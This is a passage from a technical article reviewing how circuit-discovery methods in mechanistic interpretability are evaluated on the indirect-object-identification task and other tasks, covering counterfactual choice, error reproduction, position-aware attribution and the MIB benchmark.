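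Single-token names also make it easy to write the matched prompts that EAP and EAP-IG need. Seth and colleagues explain that the two prompts must have the same number of tokens and the answer in the same place. Swapping one name for another meets both conditions. Many behaviours have no such swap; for example, Seth and colleagues' library includes an instruction-following dataset only for evaluation, because its prompts have no natural counterparts.

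### Each counterfactual sets a different task

Two counterfactuals are common for IOI. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Dan and David went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Other researchers change only the repeated name. For example, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a sentence in which Lauren and Laura are at work and Lauren gives something away, and makes Kristen the giver.

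Replacing the names with three unrelated ones changes everything about them, so patching any head that carries information about the names can have an effect. If only one name changes, the two prompts are identical up to the second "John". Attention heads attend only to the current and earlier positions, so every activation before that point is also identical, and patching it changes nothing.

In the published circuit, the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, act at the word after the first "John", before the prompts diverge. With the one-name counterfactual, their effect at that position is therefore exactly zero, whichever search method a researcher uses. A method that still selects them is detecting something they do later in the sentence, so it may be scored as matching the reference circuit without having found the role described there.

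| Change to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | What the search looks for | Can it detect the previous-token heads' work at "went"? |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated names | Parts that carry information about the names or the repetition | Yes |
| Second "John" becomes "Sally" | Parts that respond to the repetition of "John" | No |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Parts that respond to which of the two names is repeated | No |

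Wang and colleagues' patching experiments on the S-inhibition heads show how much the choice can change a result. Across six combinations of position and name information, the logit difference ranged from 3.55 to −3.16 and roughly followed

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position information is original and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for original, random or reversed name information. Randomising only the name lowered the logit difference by 1.10, while reversing both kinds of information lowered it by 6.71. Either number could serve as "the effect" of the S-inhibition heads.

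The position information seems to be relative. Patching from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "Johns" left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 compared with 3.56. That distance hardly varies within one template and name order. A counterfactual from a different template could change the distance by accident, and the researcher would then be measuring the effect of changing the sentence structure as well as the name.

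Choosing how to pair prompts is harder when a task's sentences are less regular. Haklay and colleagues also studied Winobias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to professions by gender stereotype. The prompts could reasonably be paired in several ways, each of which would have isolated a different part of the circuit. The team avoided choosing one by replacing activations with averages over 16 examples that covered all the prompt types.

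### Four accuracy figures for one model

Published figures for GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI range from about 80% to over 99%. The studies use different sentences and scoring rules.

| Accuracy | Sentences | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% (Wang and colleagues) | Over 100,000, from 15 templates in both name orders | "Mary" scores higher than "John" |
| 92.5% (Haklay and colleagues) | The same templates, ABBA order | The model predicts "Mary" |
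| 87.1% (Haklay and colleagues) | The same templates, BABA order | The model predicts "Mary" |
| 79.7% (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*) | 300, from four templates with eight objects | The first word the model writes is "Mary" |

The 99.3% comes from the easiest test, which the model would pass even if its top choice were "the". Haklay and colleagues appear to require the correct name to be the model's top choice. They give Llama-3-8B 0% accuracy on Greater-Than because it produces whitespace instead of a year, which suggests that they scored the model's actual prediction.

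*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes its 79.7% accuracy as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but their comparable figure was 99.3%, on an easier test. Most of the errors involve the phrase "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives away "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. Without those 45 prompts, its accuracy would have been 92.5%. In four other random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" never fell below 75%. Accuracy differed little between the four templates.

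One possible explanation is that "the keys to" is a common phrase, and the model continues it with something like "the car". If so, the model could still rank "Mary" above "John" on many of these prompts, and Wang and colleagues' test would count those prompts as correct. Whatever the explanation, the object was supposed to be filler, but two studies that use the same templates with different objects could report quite different accuracies.

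Haklay and colleagues, like many researchers, searched for circuits using only the sentences that the model gets right. This removed 7% to 13% of the data under their scoring rule, and a different rule would remove different sentences.

### When both names are repeated

If the circuit works by crossing out repeated names, a sentence that repeats both names should confuse the model. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives something away. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

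| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | "John" scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that extra length is not the problem. The circuit correctly predicted a weakness in the model, which is good evidence that detecting repetition matters, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. The simple procedure also fails to explain why the model still prefers "Mary" in more than three-quarters of the sentences, since crossing out both names leaves no name to output.

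In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues generated 200 prompts each for ordinary IOI, a version with a second "Mary" (DoubleIO), and a version with a third (TripleIO). They ran the full model and the published circuit on all the prompts, then built a new circuit for each variant.

| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Published circuit | New circuit |
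|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 (90% of the model) | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 (129%) | 1.62 (77%) |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 (259%) | 0.97 (79%) |

The paper also reports that the model prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. This figure is probably the average logit difference converted into a probability, since 1/(1 + e^−2.118) = 0.893, and not the share of sentences the model gets right. It should therefore not be compared with Wang and colleagues' error rate of 23.4%.

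The published circuit did better than the model on sentences that the circuit should not have been able to solve. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The published circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", so researchers replace these heads' outputs at every other position with averages. On a DoubleIO sentence, this removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated but keeps the signal that "John" is. The S-inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "John", and the circuit gives the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject.

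They measured the effect by dividing each head's attention to the token that leads to the right answer by its attention to the token that leads to the wrong answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", so its ratio was close to 1. In the isolated circuit, its ratio was above 2. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 changed in the same direction. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 already strongly favoured "John" in the full model, which may be why the model often gets these sentences right.

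The test thus supplies part of the answer, because the researcher has to know which name is the subject to decide which position to leave intact. This doesn't show on ordinary IOI sentences, where the subject is the only repeated name. The published circuit's faithfulness of about 87% therefore doesn't measure whether the circuit can work out which repeated name to suppress.

To explain how the full model handles the variants, Nainani and colleagues restored connections from the other mentions of "Mary". The DoubleIO circuit needed 10 more edges than the 110 they counted in the original circuit, and the TripleIO circuit needed 20 more. Both new circuits use all 26 original heads. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises by reusing its parts.

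There is good evidence that the main classes of heads are reused. Repeating path patching on the variants showed that the same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects, and no new head stood out. The perfect overlap is weaker evidence, because the new circuits were built by adding to the published one. They also recover under 80% of the model's logit difference, compared with 90% on ordinary IOI.

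The model also did better on DoubleIO when "Mary" came first. Nainani and colleagues link this to previous-token head 2.2, which mostly attends to whichever name appears first. The original description of the head does not mention this pattern, which would be easy to miss on ordinary IOI because only one name is repeated.

### The same edge at different positions

Most automated methods give each edge a single score for the whole sentence. Haklay and colleagues describe two problems with this. First, positive and negative scores can cancel. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another totals 5, so it looks unimportant. Second, small scores can add up across positions. An edge that scores 10 at each of 12 positions totals 120, so it ranks above an edge that scores 100 at the only position where it is used.

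They checked for both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small by comparing two rankings of the edges. For the first problem, one ranking summed EAP scores across positions, letting positive and negative scores cancel, and the other ignored the signs. The two rankings differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Rankings made the same way from different samples of sentences differed on only 3.9%, so chance does not explain the difference. A similar comparison for the second problem gave 17.5% against 3.6%.

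Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores every edge separately at each position and includes the connections through which a head reads from earlier positions. On IOI sentences, this increases the number of edges in GPT-2 small from about 32,000 to nearly 600,000.

PEAP needs to know which positions correspond across sentences. For text that does not line up, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, which they call a schema. In a sentence about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" would both be the subject, although one is longer. The score of an edge between two spans is

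g(e) = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σ gₓ(e′)

where D is the set of prompts, gₓ(e′) is the score of a token-level edge e′ on prompt x, and the inner sum covers all the token-level edges that belong to e. Haklay and colleagues wrote some schemas by hand and had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write others.

In both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the position-aware circuits for IOI matched the model's predictions with far fewer edges than ordinary circuits. Part of this gain comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit that keeps an edge has to keep it at every position. But the ranking experiment shows that ignoring position also leads EAP to choose different edges. Comparing circuits with the answer key from the ACDC paper could not reveal the improvement, because the key treats a head as the same node at every position in the sentence.

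In Llama-3-8B, the automatically written schemas did slightly better than the one people had adapted from work on GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the five roles that matter in GPT-2 small may not be the best way to divide the sentence for another model.

Schemas still require quite regular sentences, because the spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues could not combine the ABBA and BABA sentences without putting both names in one span, so they treated the two as separate datasets and based their main results on ABBA.

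### Changing more than the names

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. The researchers varied the complexity, syntax or subject matter of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence. They wrote seven versions of IOI, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit with EAP-IG and 200 for testing it.

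If Cᵢ is the circuit found on version i, and f(C, j) is the faithfulness of circuit C on version j, then the loss from using the wrong version's circuit is

f(Cⱼ, j) − f(Cᵢ, j)

The researchers counted this loss as a failure when it was larger than they would expect from random variation in the test prompts. They compared only versions that differed in the same respect, which gave seven pairs for each model.

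| Model | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Only three of the 21 IOI comparisons succeeded in both directions, none of them in GPT-2 small. IOI also accounted for four of the seven cases across all tasks in which neither circuit transferred. This test is stricter than Nainani and colleagues' because it counts any loss beyond random variation as a failure. A one-way failure may also mean only that one circuit contains the other plus extra components. The four two-way failures are the best evidence that GPT-2 small and the larger models use partly different components for different IOI sentences.

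A dataset that mixes such sentences would not necessarily reveal this. The researchers combined arithmetic prompts with prompts about which object is in which box. Llama uses different circuits for these two tasks: the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic. Yet a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. Most of its edges came from just one of the two original circuits, and only 28% belonged to both. A circuit could therefore score high faithfulness on all 15 IOI templates even if it combines several mechanisms that each handle some of the sentences.

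Zhang and colleagues kept the meaning of each sentence and changed only the wording. They wrote 15 paraphrases of every IOI prompt, using changes such as "handed" for "gave", splitting a sentence in two, or moving the place to the front ("It was at the office that John gave a drink to"). For each paraphrase, they calculated the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its weights, which shows which weights affect the answer. They then compared how much the gradients varied between paraphrases of one prompt and between different prompts:

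ratio = average distance between paraphrases / average distance between prompts

In GPT-2 small, the ratio for IOI was 0.57, the second highest of 12 tasks. It was 0.34 for Greater-Than and 0.13 for a simple subject-verb agreement task. Wording therefore affects IOI more than it affects most of the other tasks. The ratio somewhat overstates the effect of wording because Zhang and colleagues averaged over the paraphrases of each prompt before comparing different prompts, which removes some of the variation. They did this for every task, so it should not greatly affect the ranking.

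Their search method averages the gradients for each prompt over five paraphrases, then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that many prompts share. The search needs no counterfactual prompts. On IOI, its ten highest-ranked heads were all in the published circuit, as were EAP-IG's. The most important heads therefore seem to matter across a wider range of wording than the original templates cover. The paraphrases are still similar to those templates, since they all name two people, repeat one of the names and end in "to".

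### Different circuits with the same function

A different set of edges is weak evidence of a different mechanism, as the low-overlap circuits for ordinary IOI sentences showed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this by changing the inputs while keeping the task fixed. They had models continue a repeated sequence instead of using IOI, so the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" is "D".

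Researchers drew the tokens from four bands of training-data frequency, plus a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits. The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. Someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently.

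The circuits' behaviour did not support that conclusion. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also did little harm. Repeated searches on the same band found different edges too, which suggests that the search itself caused much of the variation. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the result phantom specialisation.

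A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak to find a difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task in which one cue tells the model to copy from the prompt and another tells it to answer from memory. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and their procedure detected the difference in both edges and behaviour. On the copying task, the procedure could have missed an accuracy difference of about one or two percentage points.

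When running a circuit, some researchers keep all the outgoing edges of any component that the search selected, instead of only the selected edges. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

These results can be reconciled with the failures in "Data-driven Circuit Discovery", because the two studies changed different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed which words appeared but not the structure of the sequence. Their smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results, but it also varied only how common the words were. The closest comparison for IOI is changing only the names within one template. When Chen and colleagues did this, EAP also selected different edges, which may well have served the same function. Adding a third person to the sentence or making a verb passive changes what the model has to work out, and circuits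 often failed to transfer across those changes.

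## Do circuits that pass on IOI explain the model's mistakes?

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the published circuit and circuits from three automated methods on the few standard IOI sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. They found that the circuits usually get these sentences right.

### Why an average misses the errors

An error here is a sentence on which the model scores "John" above "Mary". One of the test sets had 26,000 sentences and 225 errors:

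225 / 26,000 = 0.87%

A circuit that matched the model on every correct answer and on none of the errors would still agree with it 99.1% of the time. The average logit difference would hardly register the problem either. Suppose the model favours "John" by 0.5 on each of the 225 sentences and the circuit favours "Mary" by 0.5. If they match everywhere else, the circuit's average is higher by

225 × 1 / 26,000 = 0.009

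The model's average is about 3.56, so the circuit would get a faithfulness score of 100.2%.

Scoring a circuit against the model's own answers doesn't test whether it explains the model's mistakes if the test set contains too few of them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, counted the model's mistakes as answers that a circuit should reproduce. The published IOI circuit agreed with the model 99% of the time, but on only 100 test sentences. A sample of that size contains about one mistake, so the circuit could have scored 99% without reproducing any.

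### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

Zhang and colleagues split the prompts by whether the model answers correctly and measured agreement in each group:

A_ok = share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gives

A_err = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

The IOI comparison used only the scores of the two names. A circuit that picked a name at random would get about 50% on both measures, and one that always picked "Mary" would get 100% and 0%.

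The main test set had 100,000 sentences, of which the model got 884 wrong. The team ran the circuits on all 884 and on a sample of 10,000 that the model got right. The table gives results for two kinds of replacement value: averages and values from a single sentence with three unrelated names.

| Circuit | Size | A_ok, averages | A_err, averages | A_ok, single sentence | A_err, single sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
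| Published circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With averages, the four circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of the errors. Random guessing would have reproduced more errors than any of the circuits did. EAP-IG's circuit did best, but it still missed more than half of the errors even though it contains about a fifth of the model's edges.

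All three automated methods searched for circuits that matched the model's whole output distribution, not just its correct answers. But the model got only 135 of the 13,000 search sentences wrong, so a circuit could miss those errors with little effect on its overall match to the model. Faithfulness scores did not reveal the problem. With single-sentence values, Edge Pruning scored 1.002, where 1 is a perfect match, but reproduced 17.6% of the errors.

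The published circuit reproduced more errors with values from single sentences than with averages. This is not clearly an improvement, because the circuit also lost some correct answers, and random noise would push both measures towards 50%.

The published circuit may be right too often because it omits something that weakens the preference for "Mary", as Miller and colleagues' results imply. Nainani and colleagues also found S2 hacking, in which the test reveals part of the answer, and this may contribute too.

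### Are the errors just close calls?

The model may prefer the wrong name by only a small margin, so a slight difference between the circuit and the model could reverse the answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues tried to pair each error with a correct answer that the model had chosen by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits, and found matches for 805 of the 884 errors.

If small random differences were the whole explanation, a circuit would reproduce the matched correct answers and the matched errors equally often. With averages, the published circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the matched errors, so its gap fell only from 84 to 80 percentage points. For EAP-IG, the gap fell from 57 to 40 points. Close calls therefore explain nearly a third of EAP-IG's gap but very little of the published circuit's, and the rest of each gap comes from a bias towards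 "Mary".

One possible remedy is to weight errors more heavily during the search. In a separate set of ACDC runs, giving errors half the total weight raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the set of 26,000 sentences, those changes would mean reproducing about 62 more errors and nearly 2,000 fewer correct answers. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% agreement on errors and a similar drop on correct answers, to 91.4%.

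Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing replacement values for the sentences the model gets wrong. This recovered more errors, but simply adding a constant to the score for "John" on every sentence recovered at least as many, for about the same loss of correct answers. They set the constant's size using correct answers from the test data, which may have slightly improved its results.

The constant works because every IOI error has the same form, with "John" scored above "Mary". Shifting all the scores towards "John" reverses the closest decisions, some of which are errors. The shift doesn't explain why the model fails on one sentence and not another. A higher A_err on IOI is therefore weak evidence of a better explanation unless the circuit also beats a constant shift.

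### Restoring the missing heads

In a case study, Zhang and colleagues looked for omitted heads that would make the published circuit reproduce the errors. They could add any head at any of 25 kinds of position, such as the first "John" or three words before the end, which gave 3,574 possible additions. Gradients suggested promising ones, and the team then tested these by running the circuit. The search maximised

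A_err − 8 · max(0, L − 0.005) − λP

L is the loss in A_ok compared with the published circuit, P is the average number of nodes added per sentence, and λ is a small penalty for size. The circuit could lose up to half a percentage point of correct agreement without penalty. Each further point lost had to be offset by a gain of at least eight points in error agreement.

The final version added 63 nodes to the original 26, making the circuit more than three times as large. The team tested it on the 26,000 sentences, which they had not used in the search:

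| Circuit | Errors reproduced, of 225 | Correct answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 32 (14.2%) | 99.34% |
| Published circuit with scores shifted towards "John" | 46 (20.4%) | 98.93% |
| Published circuit with 63 chosen nodes | 169 (75.1%) | 98.93% |

The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors than the original circuit did, but 106 fewer of its correct answers. Overall agreement rose only from 98.6% to 98.7%, so that figure alone shows almost no difference between the two circuits.

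Size accounts for some of the gain. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, well below the extended circuit's 75.1%, but their median of 29.3% was about twice the published circuit's figure. The extended circuit also improved on the published one when single-sentence values were used as replacements. Error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on correct answers rose from 91.4% to 97.7%. It is less certain how the extension affects agreement on correct answers in general. On another 5,200 sentences, with averages as the replacement values, that agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half point the team had meant to allow.

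### How one wrong answer arises

One of the recovered errors occurs on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct answer is "Sara", which the published circuit chooses, but GPT-2 small and the extended circuit choose "Courtney".

In the extended circuit, the added heads carry information from the word "bone". This changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney" and therefore the queries they help form in the name movers. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

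Zhang and colleagues tested this route on all 137 newly recovered errors. They took the change in what the S-inhibition heads read from the repeated name and pasted it into the name movers' queries in the published circuit. That alone reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. They then replaced the information the added heads read from the object with what those heads would have read from "snack", and the circuit gave the right answer on 107 of the 137 sentences. Repeating the swap with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed eliminated 68 of those corrections. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-inhibition heads, though Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of a word like "bone" matters.

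A second route begins at "Mary", where the extension restores five heads in the first layer. These heads change the keys that later heads use to find the name. The ordinary name movers then retrieve "Mary" less, and the negative name movers retrieve it more. Both changes favour "John". Pasting in these keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are already in the published circuit, but only at the second "John".

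In the case study, the missing information comes from outside the circuit, but most of the recovered errors pass through the S-inhibition heads and name movers that are supposed to explain the right answers. This weakens the reasonable objection that a circuit for IOI only has to explain how the model does IOI, and that mistakes may come from unrelated behaviour elsewhere in the model. When the model chooses "Courtney", the circuit chooses "Sara", so the circuit doesn't help a researcher explain the model's choice.

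*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had already found evidence that the object matters. It compared the IOI circuit with GPT-2 small on a million pairs of original and replacement sentences and looked at the worst cases. When the two sentences shared a place and an object, the average KL divergence was 0.59 but the largest was 8.83. In each of the ten worst cases, the model gave the right name and the circuit repeated the subject. Seven of the ten involved a kiss or a necklace, and all ten used the same template, in which the two people "had a lot of fun". The 2026 study found the opposite kind of failure, so the circuit lacks contextual information that sometimes helps the model and sometimes misleads it.

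### Tasks with more errors

The docstring task gives researchers many more mistakes to study than IOI. The small model that Zhang and colleagues tested predicted the wrong argument name on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. There were 14 possible answers, so to reproduce a mistake, a circuit had to predict the same wrong name as the model.

A 500-edge EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers when averages were used as replacement values. A circuit can therefore reproduce errors as well as correct answers, but the balance depended on the replacement values. When the team trained constant replacement values to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's, agreement on correct answers rose to about 90% and agreement on errors fell to 60.0%. For the hand-made Docstring circuit, the gap between the two kinds of agreement was 41 points with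 averages but only 8 with values from another prompt, mainly because the circuit reproduced far fewer correct answers with those values.

The team also tested EAP-IG on six combinations of model and task from MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Five used ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the sixth used subtraction. The models made errors much more often than on IOI, from 5.6% of test questions for Llama-3.1 8B on subtraction to 46% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the harder ARC questions.

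Even when errors were common, the circuit reproduced a smaller share of errors than of correct answers. On the harder ARC questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the examples used for the circuit search wrong. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and 54.4% of the errors.

Circuits reproduce errors less often than correct answers, and narrow margins between answers explain more of this gap in these models than on IOI. On the harder ARC questions in Llama, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. Among correct answers with margins as small as those of the errors, it reproduced only 46.7%, slightly below its rate for errors. On the easier ARC questions in Gemma, however, circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching for margin. The matched comparison provides little evidence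 about subtraction, because only 20 of the 56 errors could be matched.

In Qwen, adjusting the scores for the answer letters raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and agreement on correct answers from 59.3% to 70.3% on 169 validation questions. Some of the circuit's failures may therefore come from losing the model's general preference for certain letters, but the adjustment does not show which components produce that preference.

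### Which part of the problem is specific to IOI

This weakness is unusually hard to notice on IOI, because errors are so rare and all take the same form. The bias that remains after matching for margin is also larger on IOI, with a gap of about 80 points for the published circuit, compared with at most 21 in the Gemma results above. Greater-Than, the usual second task, would not have exposed the problem either. Zhang and colleagues left it out because the original study reported no errors.

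Circuits also lose the model's errors on other tasks. On Winobias, Haklay and colleagues used only prompts that Llama-3-8B answered wrongly because of gender bias. Small circuits often gave the right answer, and the biased answer returned as the circuits grew. This fits the IOI case study, in which the circuit needed many more nodes to reproduce the model's mistakes.

Faithfulness scores can also be misleading on other tasks. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits on IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and a task about acronyms. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four search methods produced the circuits, the circuit rated more faithful matched the model's answers less often than the other. (On Greater-Than, any valid later year counted as a match, not just the model's exact answer.) In a separate test, they made the circuits by swapping parts of published ones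 instead of using a search method. The circuit rated more faithful was then the worse match in 6.1% of IOI pairs, and the rates across the four tasks ranged from 4.4% to 7.8%.

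## Do methods that do well on IOI do well on other tasks and models?

A method that does badly on IOI usually does badly elsewhere too. A good result on IOI is less informative, because several methods that are nearly tied on IOI in GPT-2 small perform very differently on other tasks or in other models.

### EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks

EAP estimates an edge's effect from the gradient on the normal prompt. This estimate fails when the output is flat at that point. Suppose an edge carries the value 10 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is the smaller of this value and 5. Corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference from 5 to 0, but the gradient at 10 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

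Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, an existing technique for finding which inputs a model relies on. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients:

score = (z′ − z)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ gₖ, summed over k = 1 to m

Here z and z′ are the vectors that the edge carries on the normal and corrupted prompts, and x and x′ are those prompts' embeddings. gₖ is the gradient at the receiving component's input when the model runs on the blended embeddings x′ + (k/m)(x − x′). With m = 1 this is ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5. If the blends change the example edge's value in equal steps, its values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so the score is −10 × 0.4 = −4, close to the true effect of −5.

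Blending also gives the KL divergence from the full model a non-zero gradient, so EAP-IG can use it as a metric, while EAP cannot.

Hanna and colleagues compared the two methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small and also ran exact patching, which tests each edge by replacing its value. A faithfulness of 1 again means the circuit matches the full model.

| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | EAP and EAP-IG both level off near 0.6; exact patching quickly passes 0.8 |
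| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | Both exceed 0.8, slightly behind exact patching in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "… from the year 1741 to the year 17" → a later year | EAP-IG leads by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP's circuits fail completely until they reach 1,000 edges |
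| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP is about halfway to full faithfulness; EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches it |

Comparing the two methods on IOI alone, with logit difference as the measure, would have given little reason to prefer EAP-IG.

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement because it gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, while the other methods scored that edge highly. Without it, the first MLP never receives the real sentence, and the components that depend on that MLP go wrong too. EAP also selected many heads that had no incoming edges in the circuit, and Hanna and colleagues remove such heads before testing. This left no edges in EAP's 100- and 200-edge circuits. Its 1,000-edge circuit kept 807, compared with 916 for EAP-IG.

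This mistake would barely change a method's score on the usual IOI tests. Wang and colleagues' test leaves every MLP running, so missing a connection to the first MLP would not have lowered the score. Hanna and colleagues left MLPs out of their own overlap comparison on IOI because the reference circuit omits them. The ACDC paper's list of 1,041 reference edges does cover MLPs, but a method that missed this connection would lose at most one edge, or about 0.1%.

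A circuit can overlap heavily with the published circuit and still recover none of the model's performance on the task. The smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On Greater-Than, the smallest EAP circuit that met the same condition had a faithfulness of 51%.

EAP-IG also did not beat two closely related methods on IOI. The first, a variant in Miller and colleagues' software, blends the outputs of all components at once. EAP-IG beat it on every task except IOI. The second is simpler and averages just two gradients, one from the normal prompt and one from the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement.

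EAP-IG's advantage over EAP comes from doing better on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most in a small circuit. Across all edges, its ranking agreed less well with exact patching than EAP's did, and its average error was not consistently lower.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B with 100 examples per task. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP wherever the two differed noticeably, and the complete failure on subject–verb agreement did not recur. They did not test very small circuits in these models, so it is unclear whether that failure is specific to GPT-2 small.

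### A benchmark with more tasks and models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same tasks, prompts and scores. They chose IOI and two-digit arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively. They also chose two tasks that researchers had not studied extensively, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and the ARC school science questions, in Easy and Challenge versions. They note in a footnote that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", where researchers keep raising their scores on a few familiar tests without improving their methods in general.

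The benchmark covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. Its IOI sentences come from 43 templates, compared with 15 in the original study. The prompts used to find circuits share no names, objects or templates with the prompts used to test them. The counterfactual changes only the repeated name, as in Hanna and colleagues' work.

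GPT-2 small can do only one of the four tasks, IOI. It answers 92% of the IOI prompts correctly, but just 6% of the colour questions, 3% of the ARC questions and almost no addition problems. Testing a method on ARC therefore requires changing the model as well as the task, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a difference in the results.

Methods usually rank edges by importance without saying how many to keep. MIB avoids having to choose a size by testing circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. If f(Cₖ) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, the circuit-model distance is

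CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

This is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues approximate it by joining the tested sizes with straight lines. A method that recovered nothing with half the edges and everything with all of them would score

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

which is what random circuits scored on IOI in GPT-2 small.

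The small circuits that researchers most want to understand count for very little in this score. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards. Its score is

0.019 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.034

In GPT-2 small, 2% of the edges is about 650. A method could therefore score about 0.03 even if every circuit it found with up to 650 edges was useless. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits this small, with 1% to 2% of the edges.

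### What happened outside GPT-2 small

The table gives CMD for four combinations of task and model. The last column gives the AUC for the model with a known circuit, where higher is better.

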